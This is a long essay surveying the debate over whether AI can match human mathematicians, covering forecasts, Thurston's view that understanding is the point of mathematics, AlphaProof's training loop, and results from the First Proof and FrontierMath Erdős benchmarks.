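In principle, no particular theorem is out of a machine's reach. A program could write out every string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a valid proof of a given statement. It would eventually find a proof if one exists. Otherwise it might run forever, and Church and Turing showed that no general method can tell its user when to give up. The program would be absurdly slow, but that doesn't make the proof impossible to find.

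Undecidability is also a property of infinite families of questions. For a single question, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture), a program that gives the right answer trivially exists, because either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct. Finding out which one is correct requires ordinary mathematics.

The theorems restrict people too. A mathematician who works from fixed axioms can't prove Gödel's unprovable statement from them. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people still have an advantage, because they can see that the statement is true. But they can see this only if they know that the axioms are consistent, and a machine can derive the same conclusion if it is given consistency as an assumption. People also can't write out a proof if the shortest one would fill a library the size of the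 Moon. So a machine wouldn't have to do anything these theorems rule out to reach the human level.

Dean and Naibo concede that mathematicians face particular questions instead of the general problem, and that nothing in principle prevents a machine from settling one as famous as the Millennium problems. Writing before the proofs of 2026, they relied partly on the observation that most of the machines' successes had concerned statements that some number with an easily checked property exists. If such a statement is true, a computer can confirm it by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds the number. That method can't prove Goldbach's conjecture, which is about every even number above 2, because the checking would never end. They knew of no important question of this type that automation had resolved.

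The Riemann hypothesis belongs to the second type. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to the claim that the divisors of every whole number *n* add up to at most *H* + *e*^*H* log *H*, where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 6, the divisors add up to 12 and the limit is about 12.8. Checking cases one by one cannot prove this for every *n*, so the November 2026 proof breaks the pattern, at least if work that Levent Alpöge steered in its early stages counts as automation.

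### Practice with a free referee

If the obstacle is search, reinforcement learning on checked proofs is a strong reason to think machines can overcome it. Gamburd stresses that checking a proof by computer takes no human effort, so in principle a system can practise without limit, whereas a system learning chemistry needs somebody to run each experiment.

This only helps with mathematics written in a form that a proof checker can process. In May 2026 Thang Luong, who leads a reasoning team at Google DeepMind, told Castelvecchi that people could formalize only a handful of problems. In a February trial of the First Proof benchmark, just one of the submitted solutions had been verified in Lean. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September came with 616,000 lines of Lean, and the Riemann proof is far longer. The range of mathematics that can be formalized is growing quickly, at least for projects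 that can use a large company's computers.

"Without limit" is also an exaggeration because attempts cost money, even if verdicts are free. If a theorem is so hard that only one attempt in a billion succeeds, a million attempts have about a 0.1% chance of including a success, and the system learns very little from a million plain failures. Somebody has to supply easier problems that lead up to the hard one. This kind of practice also doesn't teach the system to explain.

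It is unclear how much of the models' mathematical ability comes from having their answers checked during training. *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, quotes Timothy Chow, who finds it astounding that language models do mathematics so well without being rewarded for correct statements during training. Tony Feng, who has worked extensively with frontier models, told the blog that people overestimate the role of deliberate training. He thinks mathematical ability arises, to a first approximation, from statistical pattern matching at huge scale. But Claude Fable's reply in the same discussion cites DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model, which describes reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checked answers.

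Chow's claim conflicts with that paper, but Feng's mostly doesn't. Feng says he passed on none of his own expertise when he trained models, and a program that compares final answers doesn't need any. Companies keep their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the practice contributes. If Feng is right, checkability explains less of the past progress than its supporters think. That would give sceptics little support, because machines would have come this far while making limited use of one of their biggest advantages.

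### Nobody knows what makes a mathematician good

In May 2026 Daniel Litt was relatively unimpressed by what AI had achieved in mathematics, but thought the sceptics were wrong about its potential. He told Castelvecchi he was puzzled that the systems weren't already making big discoveries, since they had more mathematical knowledge than any person, reasoned well and never got tired or discouraged. He said part of the mystery is that nobody knows what makes a human mathematician good, or whether people have a "secret sauce" that makes them uniquely creative. Anyone who claims that machines lack something essential to mathematics should be able to identify it.

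In a longer interview with Epoch AI, from around the start of 2026, Litt said that he rarely solves a problem with one brilliant idea and usually has to spend months with it. He heard about one problem in a 2016 talk, made no progress, and solved it in 2024 using a result that others had proved only in 2023. Mathematicians also develop philosophies and analogies that feel mystical, but he suspects that these may just compress many ideas into a form a person can handle.

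He therefore saw nothing special about mathematics. The main obstacle, as in other jobs, was that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. If they started doing software projects on that scale, he wouldn't be surprised to see them produce high-quality mathematics too. The likely obstacles he listed in July 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduces, were similarly ordinary and included long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data.

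This argument is a good reply to someone who says machines can never do it, but it gives no reason to think they soon will, because if we don't know what the ingredient is, we don't know that machines have it either. A sceptic can also argue that if a system has vast knowledge, strong reasoning and endless patience but still discovers little, discovery must require something else.

Litt himself suggested that models may lack a way to get to know new mathematical objects. People do this by playing with an object, which he calls making friends with it. Peter Scholze, for example, was developing a new kind of space called Gestalten. Models could look up the paper, but Litt thought they could not become familiar with the objects unless someone trained a new model.

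He also thought that benchmarks overstate how well machines reason. A person with limited knowledge often has to work out that some intermediate fact might exist before proving it or looking it up, whereas a model that has memorised the literature already has it. A question that tests a person's reasoning can therefore be mostly a test of memory for the model. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had data that fitted this view. Epoch had rated its FrontierMath problems for background knowledge, length of execution and creativity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with high ratings for background or execution, but the creativity rating made no difference to its results.

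The big discoveries came within months of Litt's remark in May. About ten thousand software agents worked for 88 hours to produce OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which suggests that sustained effort was part of what had been missing. But one run can't show how much of the success came from that effort and how much from a better model.

### Tsimerman's forecast

Jacob Tsimerman, a colleague of Litt's at Toronto, makes the boldest version of the case. He received a Fields Medal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia on 23 July 2026, and announced the same day that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. At the end of his medal lecture a few days later, he suggested that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years, and that it would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as produce proofs. He said that some version of mathematics as it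 exists today would be lost, and that it was all right to grieve for it. This account of the lecture comes from *ICM 2026* by Freiberger and Thomas (2026), who attended the congress as editors of the mathematics magazine Plus.

He also said in an interview for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that he was "quite confident" that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Znews' *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (2026) reports that for a long time he hadn't really believed the systems would become this powerful. Then he tried ChatGPT in 2022 and wondered why something that could talk about chocolate and write poems shouldn't also be able to do mathematics. He had also tried the unit distance problem without success before OpenAI's model settled it.

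When the interviewer suggested that AI might be bad at building theories, Tsimerman replied that people had said such things before. First they said that a machine might speak but would never do mathematics, then that it might solve contest problems but never do research. In the same article, Burnham similarly complained that mathematicians tend to comment on what AI can do now without asking where it is heading.

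Recent progress has been fast. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine wrote that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. In May, Castelvecchi reported that current models produced proofs of at most three or four pages, and Luong thought Google's internal models might soon reach ten. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released on 8 September is 166 pages long. Page count is a crude measure, and thousands of agents worked together on the longer proof, but the length still increased about fortyfold in less than four months.

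It is unclear whether the trend extends to new theories. The progress from contest problems to famous open problems involved tasks with a stated goal, which theory-building lacks. But models learned to converse well from text, even though nobody had a formal test for good conversation. Burnham concluded that AI might prove unable to produce fundamentally new ideas, or might learn to with more training, and that the evidence in August fitted both possibilities.

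Klainerman demands that people who predict great machine discoveries explain how training would produce them. This applies to Tsimerman too, and Tsimerman's remark about moving goalposts doesn't provide that explanation. A forecaster can reasonably extend a trend without knowing its cause, but then he has little basis for saying where it will stop, or for being quite confident that machines will produce insightful definitions within a few years.

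Some mathematicians also doubt that Tsimerman is typical. He loves solving hard problems and being first to solve them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Peter Woit, in his July blog post *Requiem for a Field?*, places him at the problem-solving end of mathematics, where machines compete most directly. Woit had not yet seen AI do anything new and important that he would care about, but he allowed that this might be a matter of time. A commenter on the post pointed out that the biggest results so far were counterexamples and improved bounds, which people find unrewarding to work on. That objection was fair in July, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, which is neither a counterexample nor an improved bound.

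### How fast, and how evenly

People who see no barrier still differ widely over the pace:

| Who | When | What they expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borcherds | when o1 was new | AI overtakes people at research in about ten years |
| Tao | when o1 was new | no unassisted research within three to four years; full automation perhaps possible within a decade, given massive investment |
| Litt | around the start of 2026 | machines have advantages over people in many areas within 15 or 20 years |
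| Luong | May 2026 | hopes that AI and mathematicians can jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030 |
| Tsimerman | July 2026 | superhuman proofs, conjectures and definitions within a few years |

Later forecasts are not all more optimistic. Gowers had agreed years earlier that machines would eventually do mathematics without people. But after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he said in Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* that he didn't want to say it was all over, and certainly didn't want to say it wasn't.

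Litt expects progress to be uneven, which makes it hard to say when AI will become "superhuman at mathematics". He told Epoch AI that research takes many skills, and that some mathematicians who are much better than he is overall probably couldn't prove some of his theorems in the same time. He suggests thinking of a model as one more mathematician, with its own strengths and gaps. The few leading models also tended to solve the same benchmark problems, so together they offered much less variety than people do. He therefore came to think that even an AI that regularly wrote papers for the best journals, the subject of a bet he had made, would not show that machines were better than people in every part of mathematics.

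In that interview he rated the models as strong on inequalities and weak in algebraic geometry and number theory. Within a year machines had important results in both of the fields where he had rated them weak. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, in algebraic geometry, fits his account fairly well, because it is an explicit formula that a computer can check, and he expected machines to be useful in searching for examples. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the central problem of number theory, doesn't fit his account. Litt had also predicted that no AI would solve a Millennium problem autonomously within ten years, so whether he was wrong depends on how much human guidance is compatible with "autonomously".

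His general point about unevenness has proved more accurate than his list of weak fields. In autumn 2026, most of the "moderately interesting" problems in Epoch AI's collection were still open.

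## The view that proving theorems is the wrong measure

Some mathematicians would not change their opinion of AI even if machines solved every problem in Epoch AI's collection. They may accept that machines prove theorems as well as people do, or better, but they think the point of mathematics has always been what people come to understand, which none of the five levels measures directly.

### Thurston's standard

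The usual source for this view is *On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1994 essay by William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982. Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than the more obvious question of how they prove theorems, because the latter assumes that progress consists of theorems. He thinks mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics".

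One of Thurston's examples is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought they hardly doubted the result but wanted to understand why it was true, which they couldn't learn from the calculation.

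Thurston uses the derivative to explain what he means by understanding. A derivative is the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what you see when you look at a curve through ever stronger microscopes. He remembers learning each of these as a new idea and working to reconcile it with the others. The differences start to disappear once someone translates these ideas into precise formal definitions. A Lean file could therefore contain everything needed to prove theorems about derivatives but leave out most of what a good teacher knows about them.

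He also describes what happened when he proved theorems faster than anyone else. As a young man he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years of his first dramatic results, people were advising each other to stay out of the field because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He says plenty of approachable questions remained. He blames his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and his belief that other people mainly wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for theorems. The episode may be the closest precedent for a field in which a machine proves most of the theorems, though it is a single case and the explanation is his own.

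Thurston's essay was partly self-defence. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, a context that *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says readers often forget. Their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* answered that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician as extraordinarily powerful as Thurston should be careful about inferring what others need from his own experience. *As Thurston Says*, by Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, contrasts his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital tools and describe mathematical practice very differently. Thurston's standard is a respectable position among mathematicians, but they have never all agreed on it.

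### Harris on why anyone wants a proof

Michael Harris, a number theorist, applied a similar standard to AI in an essay for Boston Review in June 2026. He begins with an argument that has been circulating among mathematicians. The argument is that people said AI would never solve Go, AlphaZero solved it, Go is a game, mathematics is also a game, and therefore AI will solve mathematics. Harris writes this out in logical symbols and shows that it is invalid because it lacks the premise that whatever is true of one game is true of all of them. He is right, but Borcherds and others who compare mathematics with board games are offering the comparison as evidence rather than as a deduction, and it can be good evidence without being conclusive.

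Harris argues mainly from why mathematicians care whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. They want to know why the primes have a hidden pattern, or why they don't. In his view, mathematicians produce reasons, whether as proofs, diagrams or definitions, and these count as mathematics only if everyone can share them freely. Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis well enough for any commercial purpose. A proof that nobody can read, such as the one released in November, would then add rather little. According to Understanding AI, the proof's conclusion didn't surprise mathematicians.

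This view undervalues a proof that has been checked but that nobody understands. Many published theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and such a proof of the hypothesis would remove that assumption from all of them.

Harris also argues that mathematical understanding requires a shared culture. He quotes Andrew Blumberg, an organiser of First Proof, who says that colleagues presume good faith because a human mathematician has a reputation to protect, whereas a machine can produce wrong proofs endlessly. But this is mostly a problem of trust, and a proof checker solves much of it. Blumberg's point doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn the culture.

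The rest of the essay is about mathematics as work. Harris values it as a rare job that people do because they like it, and whose results they give away. In January a company offered members of his department $185 to $400 an hour to help train an AI model, and the company would own the results. Someone could share his dislike of this arrangement and still expect the model to become very good at mathematics.

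### Bessis on theorems as a proxy

Bessis distinguishes official math, the system of axioms and the theorems that follow from them, from "secret math", the human part. Secret math is why people invented the system, the mental techniques they use to work with it, and how it changes their thinking. He says the profession rewards only official math, and jokes that under its honour code definitions earn zero points and explanations earn negative points.

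Bessis thinks proving theorems worked as a measure for a long time because people find it so hard that they usually have to invent new concepts first. Anyone who solved a famous conjecture had almost certainly had a new idea. He made his name by solving a classical conjecture in his field, but he considers the definition he used to solve it the better piece of mathematics.

Geordie Williamson makes much the same argument using Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), he describes proof as a surrogate for understanding, which is much harder to assess. Over the past fifty years, proofs have increasingly come without understanding, and he gives the example of a 200-terabyte computer proof about Pythagorean triples.

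AI could separate them further by using what Bessis calls the Overhang, the results that would follow from connecting published papers. A mathematician typically reads a few hundred papers in a career, while a model can train on nearly all existing papers. However, Bessis once came up with a concept that felt like a stroke of genius, then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. If that is common, much of human creativity may also consist of finding things in the Overhang, as Bessis suspects.

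Bessis also judged that the best AI models could barely do canonization, which means turning code that merely passes a proof checker into library mathematics that others can reuse. This is easier to check than his other claim about current AI. Early in 2026, the company Math Inc used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The result was about 200,000 lines of Lean that passed the checker but offered no general definitions or lemmas for others to build on. Bessis expects machines eventually to surpass people at canonization too, and probably at every other part of mathematical creativity.

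### What if AI can do everything?

Thomas Koberda of the University of Virginia and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers concede far more to AI than either of them believes. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, assume that any problem a person and an AI can solve together, the AI can solve alone. They call this the Solved Axiom. They then extend it, so that the AI also explains its work better than any person could, chooses better questions and runs its own research programme. They still conclude that the world will want human mathematicians:

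1. People who can think deeply for long periods have richer lives, on the whole, than people who can't.
2. Pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to do this.
3. Most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people.
4. So there will be demand for human experts, and for places that train them.

Since a machine could write a perfect thesis, a written proof would no longer show that the candidate understands it. Departments would have to ask candidates to explain the mathematics aloud and answer questions. The theorem of the title is advice to graduate students to learn a lot of mathematics and get used to being questioned about it.

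The third step of this "theorem" is a prediction about people's preferences, so the argument isn't really a theorem. Kontorovich's evidence is that children hated learning over Zoom during the pandemic and that massive online courses flopped. Neither case shows whether students would prefer an average human teacher to an excellent artificial one. Koberda asks what happens if an AI becomes better company than any person. Kontorovich replies that most people lack the drive to sit alone with a machine, but he assumes that they would feel alone, which is what Koberda was questioning.

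Koberda also asks why people would choose mathematics over other pursuits once machines had explored it thoroughly. He would rather start from the principle that humans must keep enough understanding to evaluate what machines do. That is a better argument for public funding, but he fears that many universities will ignore it. The argument also doesn't establish how many mathematicians the world would want, and a few hundred might be enough.

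### Claims about AI and claims about mathematics

Writers who hold this view often make claims about what AI can do and about what mathematics is for in the same paragraph, and the two kinds of claim need different evidence.

| Who | What AI can do | What mathematics is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thurston | expected software to help people write formal proofs | helping people understand |
| Harris in Boston Review | lacks the shared culture that understanding needs | finding reasons, sharing them freely and enjoying the work |
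| Bessis | weak at concepts and canonization in spring 2026, but will probably surpass people | changing how people think |
| Koberda and Kontorovich | everything, for the sake of argument | for Kontorovich, valuable only in human minds; for Koberda, an unread theorem has potential value |

No result by a machine could refute the claims in the last column, so they give no reason to expect machines to fail at anything. Koberda and Kontorovich's conclusion is meant to hold even if AI is better than people at every mathematical task, so it can't be evidence that AI falls short of people. Thurston's standard doesn't exclude machines either, since a machine that gave thousands of people a clearer understanding of number theory would do very well by that standard.

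### Has the target moved?

To an outsider, this view can look like an excuse to dismiss theorems now that machines prove them, the latest of the retreats that Tsimerman described. Bessis admits that the optics are "horrible" and that nobody cares what a sore loser says.

The best reply is that mathematicians expressed this view before language models could have prompted it. Thurston published his essay in 1994. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) records that he insisted on several occasions that mathematics does not consist of definitions, theorems and proofs. In 2011 he wrote that changes in how we think are a better measure of progress than the truths we discover, and Bessis quoted that passage in a book he wrote before the recent progress in AI. The mathematician Frank Bonsall objected to the four-colour proof because he considered personal understanding the essential element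 of a proof.

This clears Thurston and anyone else who can show that they agreed with him before the machines succeeded, but not the whole profession. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said on a July panel (Quanta Magazine, *Live from ICM 2026*, 2026) that human understanding is what mathematicians have always valued, and that they had used various proxies for it. But if Bessis is right about the honour code, mathematicians gave the best jobs to the people who proved the hardest theorems, so anyone who judged them by what they rewarded had good reason to think that proving theorems was the goal.

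De Toffoli and Duede are more open to the charge. After the Riemann announcement, they argued that a proof must be shareable, intelligible and a source of human insight, so the AI "proofs" don't qualify. Their publisher's introduction calls this "a radical new definition". Bonsall's remark shows that the idea is not entirely new, but a definition that excludes a result that has just appeared will look suspicious, whatever they believed before. Thurston wanted mathematicians to keep their standard of proof and remember its purpose, so he didn't need to redefine proof.

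Akshay Venkatesh, who was on the same panel as Vakil, expected machines to change what mathematicians value. He doubted that it made much sense to ask whether machines can do what mathematicians value now. He may be right, but forecasters can't score a prediction if the standard for judging it changes before the outcome is known.

### Questions that could be forecast

Bessis calls comprehension "unbenchmarkable". If nobody can say what would count as a machine achieving it, no forecast of when that will happen can be proved wrong. He proposes a ten-level Mathematical Intelligence Scale that would give credit for building concepts, but he doesn't define the levels. Forecasters can turn some of what these authors care about into questions with dates and rules for deciding the answer.

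Forecasters could predict whether experts will adopt a definition that a machine proposed first. To make the prediction scoreable, they might estimate the probability that, by the end of 2029, at least ten papers by people with no tie to the system's developer will use such a definition in a main theorem. The developer would have to publish the transcript to show that no person suggested the definition, and specialists would have to search for older equivalents, given what happened to Bessis. Anyone who agrees with Klainerman that machines can't create concepts should give this outcome a low probability, and Tsimerman should give it a high one. Bessis could consistently say that it is unlikely by 2029 and likely by 2050.

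Another question is whether a machine's explanation will let a specialist prove something new. Something close to this has already happened. Kontorovich told the panel that about a week after OpenAI's model settled the unit distance problem, people used ideas from its solution to settle the sum-product problem, a separate question about adding and multiplying sets of numbers. Williamson and his colleagues had a similar experience while looking for large, high-dimensional cubes inside a network of permutations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a program overnight that produced very large ones, but nobody knew why it worked. The team needed several days to turn the program into a construction that people could understand, which produces cubes whose size is within a constant factor of the best possible.

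In Williamson's case, people had to provide the explanation. A stricter question would require the machine to write the explanation and the specialist to work from that alone. Researchers could run a trial in which some specialists receive only the proof and others receive the machine's explanation, then ask both groups to prove a related, unpublished result.

Koberda and Kontorovich's oral examination suggests asking whether, by the end of 2027, someone outside Anthropic will lecture on the Riemann proof and answer number theorists' questions to the satisfaction of a panel named in advance. Alpöge himself warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports.

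Thurston's experience with foliations suggests a forecast about people rather than machines. After Math Inc's announcement, Patrick Massot, an expert in formalized mathematics, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less shiny projects. To test such a forecast, one could count the contributors to formalization projects, or the doctoral theses in a field where AI has solved the main problems, and compare the numbers three years later with those in similar fields.

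These measures have weaknesses too. New concepts spread slowly, so a "no" by 2029 would be weak evidence that machines can't produce good ones. Goodhart's law also applies to any replacement for theorems. If AI companies start paying mathematicians to use their models' definitions, the number of papers that use them will be a poor measure of how good the definitions are.

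## Can mathematical judgement be learned without a mathematician's experience?

People who doubt that machines can reach human-level mathematical reasoning and people who see no barrier disagree first about judgement, especially about whether a machine's own failed attempts can replace a person's. Parts of this dispute are testable. Engineers have built systems that practise, and in 2026 several groups measured how well AI systems do on research problems under known conditions. They learned a fair amount about finding proofs, but much less about the rest of a mathematician's work.

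### How AlphaProof practises

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in the journal Nature in 2025, is a well-documented example of a system that acquires priors by trying to prove things. Its training is a loop:

1. A language model translates a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, producing millions of formal statements. Some translations don't match the original problem, and some are false. This does little harm, because the system tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and a correct proof of the wrong statement is still practice.
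2. A neural network looks at what remains to be proved. It proposes next steps, with a probability for each, and estimates how far the current position is from a finished proof.
3. A search program tries the most promising steps first. Lean either rejects a step or carries it out and returns whatever is left to prove.
4. When the search completes a proof, the training program adjusts the network. The steps in that proof become more likely next time, and the estimates of distance move towards the true distances.
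5. The improved network goes back to statements it couldn't settle before, and some of them are now within reach.

Engineers first train the network on text, code and human-written Lean proofs, because an untrained network would almost never finish a proof and so would have little to learn from.

Modest improvements at each step greatly increase the chance of completing a proof. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the network gives the right step a probability of 30% each time. If it picks steps according to these probabilities, it completes the proof about six times in a million attempts. If practice raises the 30% to 60%, it succeeds about six times in a thousand.

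After enough rounds of training, the network can guess which step to try and whether an approach looks promising. Its sense of which approaches look promising is a crude version of what Tao calls a sense of smell. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six.

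AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variants of a hard problem, tried to prove them, and adjusted its network based on the results. A mathematician who is stuck does something similar with special cases. This training changes the network's weights while it works on a problem, which weakens Asvin G.'s objection that a model's concepts stay fixed during that work.

### What the proof checker can't teach

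Practice of this kind gives a system many failures, with immediate and reliable correction. However, the system learns less from a failed search than a student does from a good supervisor. When the search runs out of time, the system doesn't learn whether the statement was false, the approach was bad or the search needed more time. A supervisor might point out that the approach can't work because the same argument would prove something known to be false, which rules out a whole family of attempts.

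The loop also doesn't reward good questions or definitions. Lean will accept a definition of "special" numbers as those that are 17 more than a cube, and a program could prove many theorems about them that interest nobody. An engineer could reward definitions that make later proofs shorter, but that might mostly produce abbreviations. So AlphaProof's loop is evidence about judging routes to a stated theorem, but it is little evidence about other kinds of mathematical judgement.

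Another way to give a machine access to failed attempts is to record them as it works. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workbench that uses Gemini models with no special training. It keeps a permanent record of failed goals and exhausted strategies, so that the software agents and the mathematician using it can plan around them. For a single project, this is roughly the material that papers leave out. The system scored 48% on FrontierMath's top tier, the highest score at the time. But it also had parallel agents, literature search and automated reviewers, so the score doesn't show how much the record of failures helped.

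Some judgement may not need practice at all. Williamson illustrates this by hiding one symbol in the middle of a proof in Hartshorne's *Algebraic Geometry*, a notoriously hard textbook. A reader who knows only what proofs look like can guess that the symbol stands for a point, but only someone who follows the geometry can tell which point. Williamson concludes that a system which predicts text very well must have some sort of understanding. He also mentions a small network that researchers trained to add whole numbers modulo 113 (where counting restarts at 0 after 112). Without being given a method, the network developed one based on the Fourier transform, a standard tool for breaking a signal into waves.

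These examples don't extend to judgement about research, though. The hidden symbol comes from a proof that somebody has already found, and following a proof is much easier than knowing which one to look for.

### AlphaEvolve's 67 problems

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a template for claims about what AI can do: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and quality. Anyone making such a claim should fill in each "some". The success rate and expense matter most for assessing judgement, because a system with good priors should need few attempts. Announcements from AI companies usually leave both out. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

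An early trial that recorded failures as well as successes used AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found Williamson's cubes. AlphaEvolve has Gemini write programs that search for mathematical objects, scores the programs by what they find, then modifies the better programs and scores them again. Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and two DeepMind mathematicians gave it a new problem every day or two for a few months in 2025. Quanta Magazine reports that, on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team got them in a day or two each, often in fields where they weren't experts.

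The trial shows how much a machine can achieve with relatively little judgement. People chose the problems, and the programs' output could be scored numerically, so AlphaEvolve could identify small improvements and build on them. The 36 matches are also hard to interpret, because Gemini may have seen the known result in training, or that result may already be the best possible.

Most proofs don't come with a score like this. A proof that is nine-tenths finished may be a day from completion or may depend on an impossible step.

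### First Proof

The First Proof project sets questions from its contributors' own research, which they have answered but not published. It ran three rounds in 2026. The February round was open to anyone, gave participants a week, and had no official grading. OpenAI said that people had selected some of its entries as the best of a few attempts. This selection is a serious flaw in a test of judgement, because picking the good attempt out of several is a large part of the skill being tested.

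For the second round, the organisers ran four systems themselves. Each received ten problems and had 24 hours to return proofs without human help. Thirty expert referees graded the submissions, which carried code names to hide which system had written them. Based on the referees' reports, the editors rated five of the 39 submissions essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. These 17 passed. Another three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the remaining 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof.

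| System | Problems passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one query per problem | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

The table is a little unfair to two systems. ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because OpenAI's servers kept failing, and the organisers think it would plausibly have passed otherwise. That is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" of the ten. Momus's developers reported faults that corrupted part of its run.

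The problems were also harder for machines than a random selection would have been. The contributors tested them beforehand on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the final ten were all problems those models had failed.

The referees' comments are more informative about judgement than the scores are. Systems did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature. Three solved the second problem by adapting a proof that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published for a similar question, and two of these even reused his labels without citing the paper. No system made substantial progress on a metric geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT. ProofCouncil found some of the ideas in the human proof but not the most novel one.

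There were exceptions. ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes by a different route from the contributors', and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Another problem was to determine whether a newly defined space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. Its contributors had spent two or three hours trying to prove something in that direction before they looked for a counterexample and immediately found one. All four systems correctly concluded that the space is not contractible. The finished submissions don't show whether the systems also spent time on the wrong answer first.

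The third round, released on 14 October, used new problems with human proofs of up to twelve pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results. An entry from ProofCouncil got nine of the ten right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven, MerLean got four, and Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, got three. Humanize, built on a model whose weights anyone can download, got none.

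ProofCouncil's score rose from six to nine in four months, but the scoring rules changed along with the problems, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The rise is therefore not a clear measure of progress, and the two rounds should not be pooled. "Correct" in the third round also includes proofs with small errors that are easy to fix. Still, nine out of ten is a strong result on set research questions, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a system trained on papers must lack usable priors.

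### FrontierMath Erdős

In September 2026 Epoch AI published results from testing AI systems on unsolved mathematics problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there. He picked them for difficulty and interest, and included only those for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof. It had no internet access but had an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

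A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, settled none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with more money. These give the best public evidence so far on how many attempts a success takes:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
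| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra solved two problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others. If it were succeeding by luck, we would expect its successes to be scattered thinly over the list. On the 56 problems it never solved, its average chance of success per attempt is probably below 2%, since at 2% the chance of failing all 172 attempts would be about 3%.

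Problem 74 is about colouring networks so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece was extremely close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the pieces are close enough to needing two, three colours always suffice for the network. Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six solutions contain three distinct arguments. Since Astra went against the experts' guess and reached its answer by three routes, it deserves to be credited with a good prior, at least for this problem.

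But a single attempt may include many dead ends. The successful attempts on problem 74 took between 5 and 19 hours, during which Astra could call on helper agents and run code. A person who solved the problem after six hundred false starts would also be credited with one success in one attempt. These figures are therefore compatible with Gowers's suspicion that models succeed by trying many ideas until one works.

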